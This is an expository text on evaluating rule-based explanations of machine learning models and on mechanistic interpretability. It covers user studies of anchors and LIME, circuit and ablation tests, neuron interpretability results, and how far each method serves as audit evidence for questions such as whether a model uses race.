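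Choosing a reference profile raises a similar question about which inputs count. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their method with a very favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on each factor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a profile close to the approval line, because a refused applicant needs to know where the application fell short of the standard for approval. They also cite official guidance that lists comparison with applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark as one acceptable method. Someone testing a loan rule by breaking its conditions could likewise take the replacement values from people who only just received the opposite decision from the model.

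## What people conclude from rules

Fidelity tests compare a rule with the model, but they don't show whether readers will draw the right conclusions from the rule. Researchers can find that out only by experimenting with people. Experiments so far have measured whether readers correctly predict the model's output, recognise the cases a rule covers and notice a fault in the model, and how confident they feel. A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on the others.

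### Predicting a model from one or two anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors and LIME on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Each student first looked at ten of a model's predictions without explanations, then predicted the model's answers for ten new cases. They predicted ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing two. Every student used anchors for one dataset and LIME for the other. The researchers told them to answer only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

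All figures in the table except the times are percentages. The fourth column is a rough estimate of how often students would have been right if they had guessed on the cases they skipped and got half of those right.

| Data and explanation | Cases answered | Correct among those answered | Correct overall with guessing | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, none | 79.6 | 54.8 | 54 | 29.8 |
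| Income, one from LIME | 89.2 | 68.3 | 66 | 28.5 |
| Income, one anchor | 43.1 | 100.0 | 72 | 13.0 |
| Income, two from LIME | 78.5 | 89.9 | 81 | 37.8 |
| Income, two anchors | 62.3 | 87.4 | 73 | 10.5 |
| Rearrest, none | 63.5 | 83.1 | 71 | 35.7 |
| Rearrest, one from LIME | 55.4 | 98.1 | 77 | 24.6 |
| Rearrest, one anchor | 24.6 | 97.8 | 62 | 14.4 |
| Rearrest, two from LIME | 63.1 | 72.9 | 64 | 24.4 |
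| Rearrest, two anchors | 45.4 | 95.8 | 71 | 19.2 |

After one anchor on the income data, students made no mistakes but answered fewer than half of the cases. With LIME, they answered twice as many and got almost a third of those wrong. After two explanations, students were no longer more precise with anchors, and they still answered more cases with LIME. On the rearrest data, precision was equal after one explanation and much higher with anchors after two. Such swings are not surprising in a study this small. If half of the students used each method, the 100% precision after one anchor on the income data is based on about 56 answers.

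With guessing included, each method leads in two of the four comparisons. The consistent advantage of anchors is speed.

Anchors did better on a system that answers questions about photographs. After students saw one anchor, 93.0% of their answers were correct for one photograph and 98.9% for another, compared with 57.5% and 76.3% after one LIME explanation. On the first photograph, LIME raised the share of questions that students answered from 39.8% to 71.5%, but the share of their answers that were correct fell slightly, from 61.5% to 57.5%.

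Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that students with anchors knew when a rule did not apply to a case. The high precision supports this, but the published coverage figures count the cases students answered, whether or not the rules covered them. For simulated users, the average anchor covered at most 11% of income cases. Students who answered 43% must have seen unusually broad rules or gone beyond the rules they saw, perhaps by using the ten predictions shown to them at the start.

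### When people have to answer every case

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five explanation methods, including Anchors and LIME, on 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The models were neural networks that classified film reviews and incomes, and the students gave 2,166 answers in all.

In the first of two tasks, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, put them away, and predicted the model's answers for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the second task, they saw an input and the model's prediction for it and predicted the model's answer for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

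This design makes it harder for anchors to score well, mainly because students could not skip a case. A student who predicts perfectly where a rule applies but guesses everywhere else gains little overall if the rule is narrow. Hase and Bansal also made the model's right and wrong predictions equally common. Otherwise, because the income network was right about 83% of the time, a student who was good at guessing people's real incomes could appear to understand the model.

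Anchors raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points on the income data and 1.7 on film reviews. The 95% confidence intervals run from −3.6 to 13.6 and from −7.7 to 11.1, so the data neither establish a benefit nor rule out a useful one. By task, the gains were 0.9 points on new cases and 5.7 on altered ones, neither statistically significant. LIME's gain of 11.3 points on the income data was significant, but Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons and only two were significant at the 5% level, where about one would be expected by chance.

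Some of these gains may not come from the explanations. Students in the first task studied the examples twice, and every group had explanations the second time. On the other hand, students had to work from memory, which some found difficult, and Hase and Bansal did not select explanations for broad coverage. They acknowledge that doing so might help both Anchors and LIME on new cases.

The two studies are compatible because a reader with an anchor may predict the model very reliably on the cases the anchor covers without being any better than before at predicting it in general.

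### Rules against other formats

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) ran a much larger experiment, with 340 people and 27,600 trials. Participants saw a decision tree, a list of weights or both, and predicted how neural networks would classify wines and mushrooms from six features. Each explanation was a surrogate for the whole model, unlike an anchor.

Weights helped more for wine, where the features had roughly linear effects, and trees helped more for mushrooms, where they did not. People predicted significantly less accurately when they had to remember a tree than when they could see it on the screen, but this was not the case with weights. Having to remember the anchors may therefore also have made students' predictions less accurate in Hase and Bansal's first task.

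Participants found it harder to change one feature so that the model's answer reversed. A computer simulation of human reasoning, which Rawshan and colleagues fitted to the responses, suggests that people who had seen trees chose whichever feature came to mind in about 43% of these trials. Moving a feature across one of the tree's cut-offs worked badly for wine, because the tree's cut-offs did not match the network's. LORE's counterfactual rules often failed, probably for the same reason.

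Delaunay and colleagues compared anchors, LIME and counterfactual explanations with 280 people recruited online. Participants saw predictions about obesity or rearrest and had to select the features the model had used. Some saw an explanation as text, some saw one as a chart, and some saw none. For obesity, anchors led to the most accurate selections, with a median precision of 0.9. Counterfactual explanations led to a median precision of about 0.3, no better than having no explanation.

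However, Delaunay and colleagues scored these selections by comparing them with the explanation, not with the model. A participant who repeated an irrelevant condition from an anchor would have received full credit. The result provides good evidence that people can pick out the features in a rule, but little evidence about whether they understand the model.

### Confidence and understanding

In the study by Ribeiro and colleagues, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors to LIME, and 24 thought anchors would make them more precise. The other two expected to do better with LIME but did better with anchors.

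Hase and Bansal asked students to rate from 1 to 7 whether an explanation showed why the model gave its answer. Anchors averaged 5.0 for incomes and 3.9 for film reviews. The researchers found no evidence that students who rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict the model's answer to the altered case correctly. Delaunay and colleagues also found no correlation between how well participants thought they understood the model and how accurately they selected features. Readers' opinions of a rule are therefore a poor test of whether it has helped them.

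Stating the model's rule is not a reliable test either. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants learned to predict a model that followed a known rule about local peaks and troughs in its input. With fully correct explanations, 14 people could state the rule, and 12 of them predicted at least 80% of the model's answers. With less correct explanations, 17 could state it, but only 8 of them reached 80%. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory, partly because a brief mention of "peaks" could count as a correct statement.

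Rules may also persuade people to accept wrong predictions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, reports that explanations based on rules or examples often increased people's reliance on a model even when it was wrong. But Delaunay and colleagues found no significant difference between types of explanation in how often people switched to the model's answer.

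The survey also describes an experiment with 100 people in which longer explanations slowed readers down and left them less satisfied. This is a drawback for proven rules, which are often much longer than anchors.

### Taking a sufficient condition for the cause

A reader learns little from an anchor once one of its conditions fails, as an example from Hase and Bansal shows. A network classified a film review as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced that word with "teary" and included two other changes, and the network classified it as negative. The rule no longer applied, so it gave no grounds for predicting either answer. Across all the explanation methods, only seven of 13 responses to this case were correct.

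A reader who thought "bittersweet" caused the positive prediction would have expected a negative one without that word, and would have been right by luck. The same reasoning would fail for the loan applicant who qualified in two separate ways, since the model would still approve that applicant if the conditions of one rule were not met.

None of the experiments described here measured this mistake directly. Hase and Bansal's altered cases come closest, but overall accuracy cannot reveal the mistake, because people who make it still answer correctly whenever the prediction reverses. A direct test would use only cases in which a condition fails and the model's answer stays the same.

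Explanations that language models write for their own answers have a similar limit. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predicted a model's answer to a follow-up question well when the explanation stated a criterion that the model also applied to the follow-up. They struggled when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation did not address, and some persuasive explanations distracted them. These findings come from participants' written reasons, which show how the errors arise but don't measure how common they are.

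### Noticing that a model is unfair

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people notice bias in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* In a series of experiments, 818 non-experts saw loan decisions explained by five tools, including Anchors, and answered questions about the model's reasoning, its fairness and their trust in it. The better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, largely because they noticed the bias.

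This result is about explanations in general and does not show that rules expose bias better than other formats. One comprehension question was which feature had the most predictive power, but a plain rule does not rank its conditions.

Trust also depended on how the explanation looked. Making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Changing the display so that people perceived less bias raised it by 0.19, although the model was as biased as before.

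Lakkaraju and Bastani found a much larger effect when rules left out the features that readers objected to. They first asked law students which features a bail model should not use, and the top answers were race and gender. They then showed 41 of the students either their bail model, which used race and gender, or one of three rule sets that closely matched it. Each student decided whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

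| What the student saw | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| Rules with none of those four features | 70% |
| Rules with past jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

With only about ten students in each group, the difference between 70% and 88% means little, but the gap between the two groups that saw race and gender and the two that didn't is too large to be chance.

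The reasons the students gave show that they looked for race and gender in the rules and rejected the model when they found them. But they wrongly assumed that a feature missing from the rules was also missing from the model, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations were correlational, not causal. The study therefore provides direct evidence that people can mistake the conditions in a rule for the basis for the model's decisions, even when output fidelity is high.

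Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students explore several explanations of the same model, using software that can show the model's predictions separately by race or gender. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to show that this approach works, but it is sensible because it lets readers check a feature that a single rule set might omit. As with the COMPAS scores, though, a difference in predictions between racial groups would not prove that the model uses race.

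## Rules about a network's internal units

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal units and connections to find out how it computes its output. Researchers with access to these internals can investigate what the outputs cannot reveal, such as whether the network uses a feature or merely gives answers that correlate with it. They sometimes write rules whose conditions concern activations instead of input features, as in "if units 4 and 17 are active, the network predicts 'husky'". Such a rule can fit every recorded activation and still describe a by-product of the computation, so testing it properly requires changing the activations.

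### Testing a claim by changing the network

Researchers run the network on some inputs and record the values of its units. From these records they form a claim about a unit and use it to predict how the output would change if the unit had a different value. They then set the unit to that value, run the rest of the network as usual and compare the output with the prediction.

Ablation switches a unit off, usually by setting its activation to 0 or to an average. Activation patching replaces a unit's activation with the one it had on another input.

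These tests can distinguish networks that compute the two-of-three classifier in different ways. Suppose one network has a single internal unit that adds x1, x2 and x3, and the network outputs 1 if the sum is at least 2. Another has a unit for each pair of features, which is on when both features are 1, and the network outputs 1 if any pair unit is on. The two networks agree on all eight inputs, so every rule about inputs and outputs has the same precision, coverage and exact validity for both, but ablating their internal units reveals the difference.

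| Input | Normal output of both networks | Adding network, sum set to 0 | Pair network, unit for x1 and x2 switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The other four | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting the sum to zero in the adding network changes all four positive answers, while switching off the pair unit in the pair network changes only the answer for 110. So the rule "if x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, the output is 1" has its own unit in the pair network but not in the adding network.

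Patching leads to the same conclusion. We can run each network on the input 110 and replace one internal value with its value on 011. In the adding network, the sum is 2 for both inputs, so the output stays at 1. In the pair network, the unit for x1 and x2 is off for 011, so copying its value changes the output to 0.

Both tests can mislead. On input 111, switching off one pair unit has no effect because the other two are still on, so a researcher who tested only that input might conclude that the unit does nothing. The result also depends on the replacement value. The sum averages 2.25 over the four inputs with output 1. If a researcher sets the sum to 2.25 instead of 0, the adding network outputs 1 for every input, so only the four negative answers change.

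### Rules between layers

Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, introduced ExplaiNN, a program that finds rules connecting groups of neurons in different layers. It is meant to show how information passes through the network. DeepRED and ECLAIRE also learn rules from activations, but they use the rules to build a surrogate that maps inputs to classes.

The program records which neurons are on, meaning their activation is above 0, for each picture in a dataset. It then looks for rules of the form X → Y, meaning that the neurons in Y are usually on when those in X are. It starts at the output, where X is a set of classes and Y is a group of neurons in the last hidden layer. The next search uses that group as X and looks for Y one layer further back.

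Like Premise, ExplaiNN looks for the shortest description of the data, which here are the recorded activations. It adds a rule such as "husky → neuron on" only if the rule saves more bits than it takes to state.

Activations are noisy, so ExplaiNN can treat X as an m-of-n condition, like those in TREPAN, and choose m. With m = 1 the condition is an "or", which a rule about several classes needs because each picture gets only one class. There are too many possible sets of rules to try them all, so ExplaiNN starts with rules that each have one neuron in Y and merges those with similar conditions as long as this shortens the description.

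In artificial data with up to 500 planted rules, ExplaiNN found most of them and returned no redundant ones. On VGG-S, an ImageNet image classifier, one rule linked seven dog breeds, including the pug and the Pekinese, to five neurons. Fischer and colleagues generated an image that activates all five neurons together, and it showed the flat face these breeds share. Images for the individual neurons showed little that was recognisable. Other rules identified neurons for huskies only, for malamutes only and for both. A chain of rules for a group of other breeds led to features of dogs photographed from the side, which the researchers took as a sign that the network had overfitted its training images.

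ExplaiNN's rules go from the class to the neurons. "Husky → these neurons" means that huskies usually activate the neurons, but other pictures may activate them too. In the terms used for input rules, ExplaiNN measures something closer to necessity than to precision.

Fischer and colleagues tested some of their rules by intervention. For each class, they zeroed the weights to the class's output from the neurons in the last hidden layer that a rule linked to that class. Accuracy on the class fell to 0 in most cases, and it fell much further than when they zeroed the same number of random weights into that output. The network then often predicted a similar class, such as "spotted salamander" for a fire salamander.

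The result confirms that the neurons matter for the class, but a random choice of neurons is a weak baseline. Neurons that are usually on for a class are likely to include those that add most to its score, whereas a random choice includes many that are off or that lower the score. Zeroing the same number of the largest weights would have been a harder baseline. The test also doesn't show that the neurons work as a group, and it covers only the last step. The rules between earlier layers, including those about dogs seen from the side, fit recorded activations but weren't tested in this way.

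### Logical descriptions of single neurons

A rule can also describe what makes one neuron respond. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for formulas that combine labelled concepts with "and", "or" and "not". For one neuron in a scene-recognition network, they found the formula "(water or river) and not blue".

They counted a neuron as on at the 0.5% of image positions where its activation was highest, and scored each formula by how well it matched those positions:

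IoU = (positions where the neuron is on and the formula is true) / (positions where either holds)

The method used a beam search like the one in Anchors and kept the ten best formulas at each step. For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A formula with ten concepts reached 0.17 and showed that the neuron responds to sports fields in general, though not to football fields. Across the layer, the average score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten.

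Even the higher score, 0.099, is low. At that score, a neuron and a formula that each pick out 1,000 positions share only about 180 of them. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated ones. With scores this low, both percentages describe only the part of each neuron's behaviour that the formulas capture.

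Later work addresses two further limitations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, point out that the formulas cover only a neuron's highest activations, and propose separate formulas for several activation ranges. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces beam search, which may miss the best formula, with a search guaranteed to find it.

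Mu and Andreas used their formulas to predict how edits to an input would change the network's answer. The neuron for non-blue water contributes to the class "swimming hole", and colouring the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto". They also studied a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another. One of its neurons responds to "nobody" in the second sentence and favours the answer "contradiction". When they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network wrongly answered "contradiction".

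These edits provide stronger evidence than a good fit to recorded activations because they test predictions. But they change the input and not the neuron, so any other part of the network could be responsible for the new answer. The blue water, for example, had the same effect on several networks that don't contain the neuron. Mu and Andreas suggest that all of them had learned the same bias from their training data. They warn against treating the formulas as causal proof, and against concluding that a network ignores a concept because no formula includes it.

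### Sparse autoencoders and attention rules

Neurons that respond to unrelated things led many researchers to look for better units, such as the features that Friedman and colleagues found in GPT-2 small with a sparse autoencoder. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes how such an autoencoder works:

1. An encoder turns the layer's activations into a much longer list of feature values.
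2. A filter keeps the largest values and sets the rest to 0.
3. A decoder turns the remaining values back into an approximation of the original activations.

An autoencoder is a surrogate for one layer of the model, so a claim about its features may be true of the surrogate but not of the model. To check how well it approximates the layer, a researcher feeds its output into the rest of the model and compares the resulting answers with the normal ones.

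Friedman and colleagues' analysis omits whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. But they derive their rules from the model's weights, so the rules have a basis in its mechanism that formulas fitted to activations lack.

Exceptions to a rule can arise because an attention layer divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens so far. For example, one feature becomes active at "com" when "://" came earlier, a pattern that marks the end of a web address. If "twitter" also occurs, it draws attention away from "://" and slightly lowers the feature's activation, so the feature stays off. Depending on the rule, 5% to 25% of the examples with the usual pair of tokens also contained such a distractor.

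Friedman and colleagues tested this by adding one to four copies of a distracting token to the start of real passages. The feature's activation weakened with each added copy, as the exceptions predict. This test intervened on the input and was limited to the first attention layer. They scored the ordinary rules only on how well the rules predicted activations. They did not switch off any internal connection named in a rule, or check whether the features affect GPT-2's next word.

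### Circuits and the tests they have to pass

A circuit is a small part of a network that is thought to produce a particular behaviour. It may consist of attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer), neurons, autoencoder features or the connections between them. Researchers commonly require a circuit to be faithful (it reproduces the behaviour on its own), complete (the behaviour disappears without it) and minimal (it contains nothing unnecessary).

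*Sparse Transformer* (2026) measures the first two with the probability P that the model gives to a certain next word:

faithfulness = P(word, using only the circuit) / P(word, whole model)

completeness = P(word, with the circuit switched off) / P(word, whole model)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. One circuit explained why a small model continued "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". Of the circuits for 15 further examples, 14 reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95 with no more than 50 neurons, and the median was 12 neurons. This is a good result, but each circuit explains only one prediction, and the model's architecture was designed to make its neurons easier to study.

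The pair network shows why both measures are necessary. On the input 111, the unit for x1 and x2 alone produces the output 1, so as a circuit it has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But switching it off leaves the output at 1, so its completeness is also 1, the worst possible value here. Each of the other two pair units has the same scores. Only the circuit containing all three units has a completeness of 0.

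Circuits in larger models can fail completely. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) names 67 attention heads that, with some later layers, are supposed to let a language model pick up a labelling task from examples in its prompt. The test kept these parts and, at the final step where the model answers, replaced every other head's output with its average over ordinary text. The margin in favour of the right answer fell from +1.13 to between −0.8 and −0.9, so the named parts preserved none of the behaviour. The paper stresses that the result depends heavily on the replacement value, as it does for the adding network. It also points out that dividing the answer's score exactly among the components doesn't show that the named ones are enough without the others, because such a division always adds up.

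Comparing a circuit with random ones guards against the crudest errors. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits did better than each of 100 random sets of connections of the same size. But random sets are easy to outperform, and doing so does not rule out that another well-chosen circuit would do just as well.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether a task uses the same circuit from one example to the next and whether different tasks use different circuits. They studied five language models on six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice science questions. Patching every component separately would have been too slow, so they estimated the effects with two faster methods. They defined a task's circuit as the components that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the examples.

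Circuits of whole attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers of neurons between attention layers) were consistent across examples. With one of the methods, the task's circuit made up a median of 88.6% of the circuit for a single example. But these circuits were hardly specific to their tasks, since switching off a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's. When the components were individual neurons, switching off a task's own neurons did far more damage than switching off another task's, but the shared neurons made up only 3.9% of a typical example's circuit.

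It is hard to write a useful short rule about a network's internal units, because a rule about large components may describe what the model does on almost any task, while one about neurons may hold for one example and not the next.

The circuits depended more on the method than on the task. On Li and Subramani's scale, where 1 means that two circuits are identical, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Many of the circuits still passed the ablation test, meaning that removing them did more harm than removing a random set of similar components. Circuits can therefore pass this test even when the methods disagree seriously about which components matter.

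### When several mechanisms pass

Such disagreement might come from imperfect search methods. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ruled this out by using networks so small that they could check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of its inputs perfectly. Many circuits inside it reproduced its behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations as a series of logical steps.

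They also worked in the other direction, starting from a proposed algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. They tested each match by changing a step in the algorithm and the matching neurons in the network, then checking that both gave the same answer. Two different algorithms for XOR passed with perfect scores, each in several places in the same network.

The pair network can pass a test like this for an algorithm that it doesn't seem to follow. Suppose someone claims that it counts the 1s in the input, and treats the three pair units as a single variable representing the count. No units on means fewer than two 1s, one on means exactly two, and all on means three. Copying the state of all three units from any input to any other then produces the output that the claim predicts, although no unit adds anything up. A finer test copies only the unit for x1 and x2. Copying its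 state from 011 to 110 turns the output to 0, which contradicts the claim because both inputs contain two 1s.

An intervention can therefore refute a proposed mechanism more easily than it can identify the correct one. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept several explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or helps to control it. Researchers who want to know which steps the network takes need stricter criteria.

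A more basic check is to apply the same method to an untrained network. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders, and even causal analyses, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. An explanation of a trained network is more convincing if the method does not produce an equally good one for an untrained copy.

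### How far single neurons have one meaning

Autoencoders and their approximation errors would matter less if researchers could understand the original neurons. Several results from 2026 suggest that they often can. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoder features.

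In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure used. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models.

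Whether a neuron has "one main job" is partly a matter of judgement. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as natural growth from one idea to the next. Another neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to voyages in general, so the result also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary.

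*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, offers stronger evidence because it includes interventions. In one test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values that a language model had predicted from a short description of the neuron. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neuron off. A mere list of words associated with the neuron would be unlikely to achieve this. The 95% accuracy they report for predicting when a neuron is active is less impressive, because the comparison was with random text. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

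In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for prompts about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and it makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

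This figure does not support Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron that added one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one in others, but never both at once, would not count against it. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them have meanings related to the fact. A readable neuron is therefore seldom the whole mechanism. The neurons they selected as detectors of harmful text in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

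In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, each token passes through only selected parts of a layer, which together contain 4,096 neurons. Keeping the strongest 320 of these and switching off the rest raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. But a rule that listed all the neurons kept in every layer would still have thousands of conditions.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. Within each of four families of models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Individual neurons may thus be easy to describe in a large model while the complete list of those behind a prediction keeps getting longer.

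All these figures also depend on the text that researchers run through the models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replies to the Goodfire results by noting that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A neuron with one clear meaning in ordinary text may behave differently in those situations.

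## Rules and mechanistic interpretability as audit evidence

An auditor checks a model for someone who has to rely on it, such as a regulator, a customer or the company that wants to release it. Auditors usually want to know whether the model uses a particular feature, whether it will behave the same way on new inputs, whether it does anything nobody has thought to look for, and whether the people it affects can get a reason for its decisions.

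For now, rules and mechanistic methods can only be compared indirectly on these questions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, discusses both, but no experiment seems to have given conjunctive rules to some auditors and mechanistic tools to others and compared what they found. Most of the evidence on rules comes from tabular data on loans or prisoners, while most of the evidence on mechanistic tools comes from language models.

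### What one anchor shows about race

Ribeiro and colleagues published this anchor for their 400-tree rearrest model: if a person is male, black and unmarried, has 1 to 5 prior convictions, and committed a crime that was not against property, the model predicts rearrest. They trained the model on data in which the two outcomes were equally common, so it presumably predicts rearrest for about half of all people. A precision of 95% is far above that baseline.

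The rule is some evidence that the model uses race, because a condition on a feature that the model does not use has no advantage in the search. Such a condition can still enter a rule by chance, so one rule that includes "black" is weak evidence. But race and gender featured prominently in the anchors for this model, and the same two features would not keep appearing by chance.

The rule does not show how much race matters. Suppose half of the sampled men are black, and race is unrelated to the features that the rule leaves free. If the search drops "black" from the rule and keeps the other four conditions, then

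precision without race = ½ × (precision for black men) + ½ × (precision for other men)

Suppose the precision for black men is 0.96. If the model also predicts rearrest for 92% of the other men, the shorter rule has a precision of 0.94, just under the threshold, so the search adds "black". If the model predicts rearrest for only 24% of the other men, the shorter rule has a precision of 0.60, and the search also adds "black". The published rule is the same in both cases, even though the model predicts rearrest at nearly the same rate for both groups in the first case and four times as often for black men in the second. Anyone who publishes an anchor with a condition on race should also publish its precision with that condition reversed, which takes only a few hundred more queries.

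An anchor that omits race can also limit how much race could affect the predictions. The rule "no prior convictions, no prison violations, crime not against property, therefore not rearrested" applies to people of any race. If both values of race are equally likely and the software draws them independently of the other features, anyone whose prediction depends on race is an exception to the rule half of the time. A precision of at least 0.95 allows at most 5% exceptions, so changing race could reverse the prediction for at most 10% of the people the rule covers.

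### Settling whether the model uses race

The most direct test of whether a model uses race is to take real records, change only the race field and query the model again. One reversed prediction proves that the model uses the field, because nothing else changed. If no prediction reverses, the test only puts an upper bound on the true reversal rate, and more records give a tighter bound. With 1,000 randomly chosen records, the rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The auditor should also record how the model's score changes, since a shift too small to reverse one prediction may reverse another closer to the decision boundary.

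An auditor who has the trees can ask a solver a more general question, namely whether there are any two inputs x and x′ for which

x and x′ agree on every feature except race, and f(x) ≠ f(x′)

If the solver proves that no such pair exists, race does not change the predicted class anywhere in the input space. Running this query would probably take longer than checking an anchor, because it involves two copies of the model.

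For a single defendant, the auditor can look for a guaranteed rule without race by running the deletion algorithm and testing race first. If the algorithm deletes race, the defendant's other values guarantee the prediction, so changing race alone could not have reversed it. If the algorithm keeps race, changing it would reverse the prediction, and every guaranteed rule for this defendant includes it.

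A rule without race doesn't show that the model ignores race, however. Suppose a model predicts rearrest when a man meets at least two of three conditions: he is black, he is unmarried, and he has prior convictions. For a man who meets all three, "unmarried and has prior convictions" is a guaranteed rule without race. But for a married black man with prior convictions, the prediction depends on race. An auditor who stopped at the first man's rule would miss this, while the solver's search for a pair would find it.

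Intervening on an internal representation makes little sense for a set of decision trees. Their nearest equivalent to an internal unit is a split on race, and an auditor with access to the trees can list these splits. If there are none, the model does not use the race field.

The method is more useful when there is no such field. A language model that reads case files might infer race from a name or an address, and an auditor can't remove every clue from the text without changing other things. A researcher could instead look for a pattern of activations that tracks race, replace it with the pattern from a similar file about someone of another race, and see whether the prediction changes. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that explaining behaviour requires showing how components act on one another, so finding the pattern is not enough. If the prediction doesn't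 change, the network may still hold the same information elsewhere.

A model that provably ignores the race field can still treat racial groups very differently, because other features may correlate with race. To find out whether it does, an auditor has to compare its predictions and errors across groups.

### Whether the model will behave the same on new inputs

A precision estimated from samples applies only to inputs drawn in the same way, and a proof applies only to the specified input space. A developer can also build a model that looks harmless on artificial test inputs. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that deliberately fooled LIME.

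Knowing how a model works should help to predict its behaviour in untested situations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether current tools help with such predictions. Their system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in a language model's answers and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma misread a short piece of code. The call randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 answers.

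This finding amounts to a rule, "if the parameters are called max and min, Gemma misstates the range", and renaming them is a rule-breaking test. CHIVE produced thousands of such results. Karvonen and colleagues then gave another AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations:

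- a sparse autoencoder, which lists the active features with short labels
- an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary sentences

None of the tools helped the agent. Access to a tool changed its score by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the cause appeared explicitly in the natural-language autoencoder's output in only 0.6% of cases.

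The result covers only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that change activations, because an agent could have used those methods to run something close to the experiment it was supposed to predict. They also note that anyone who can query a model can try the edit, so internal tools matter most when no such experiment is possible. In a post about the paper, they still conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive evidence. Their conclusion carries some weight because several of them work at Anthropic, which uses such tools in its safety reports.

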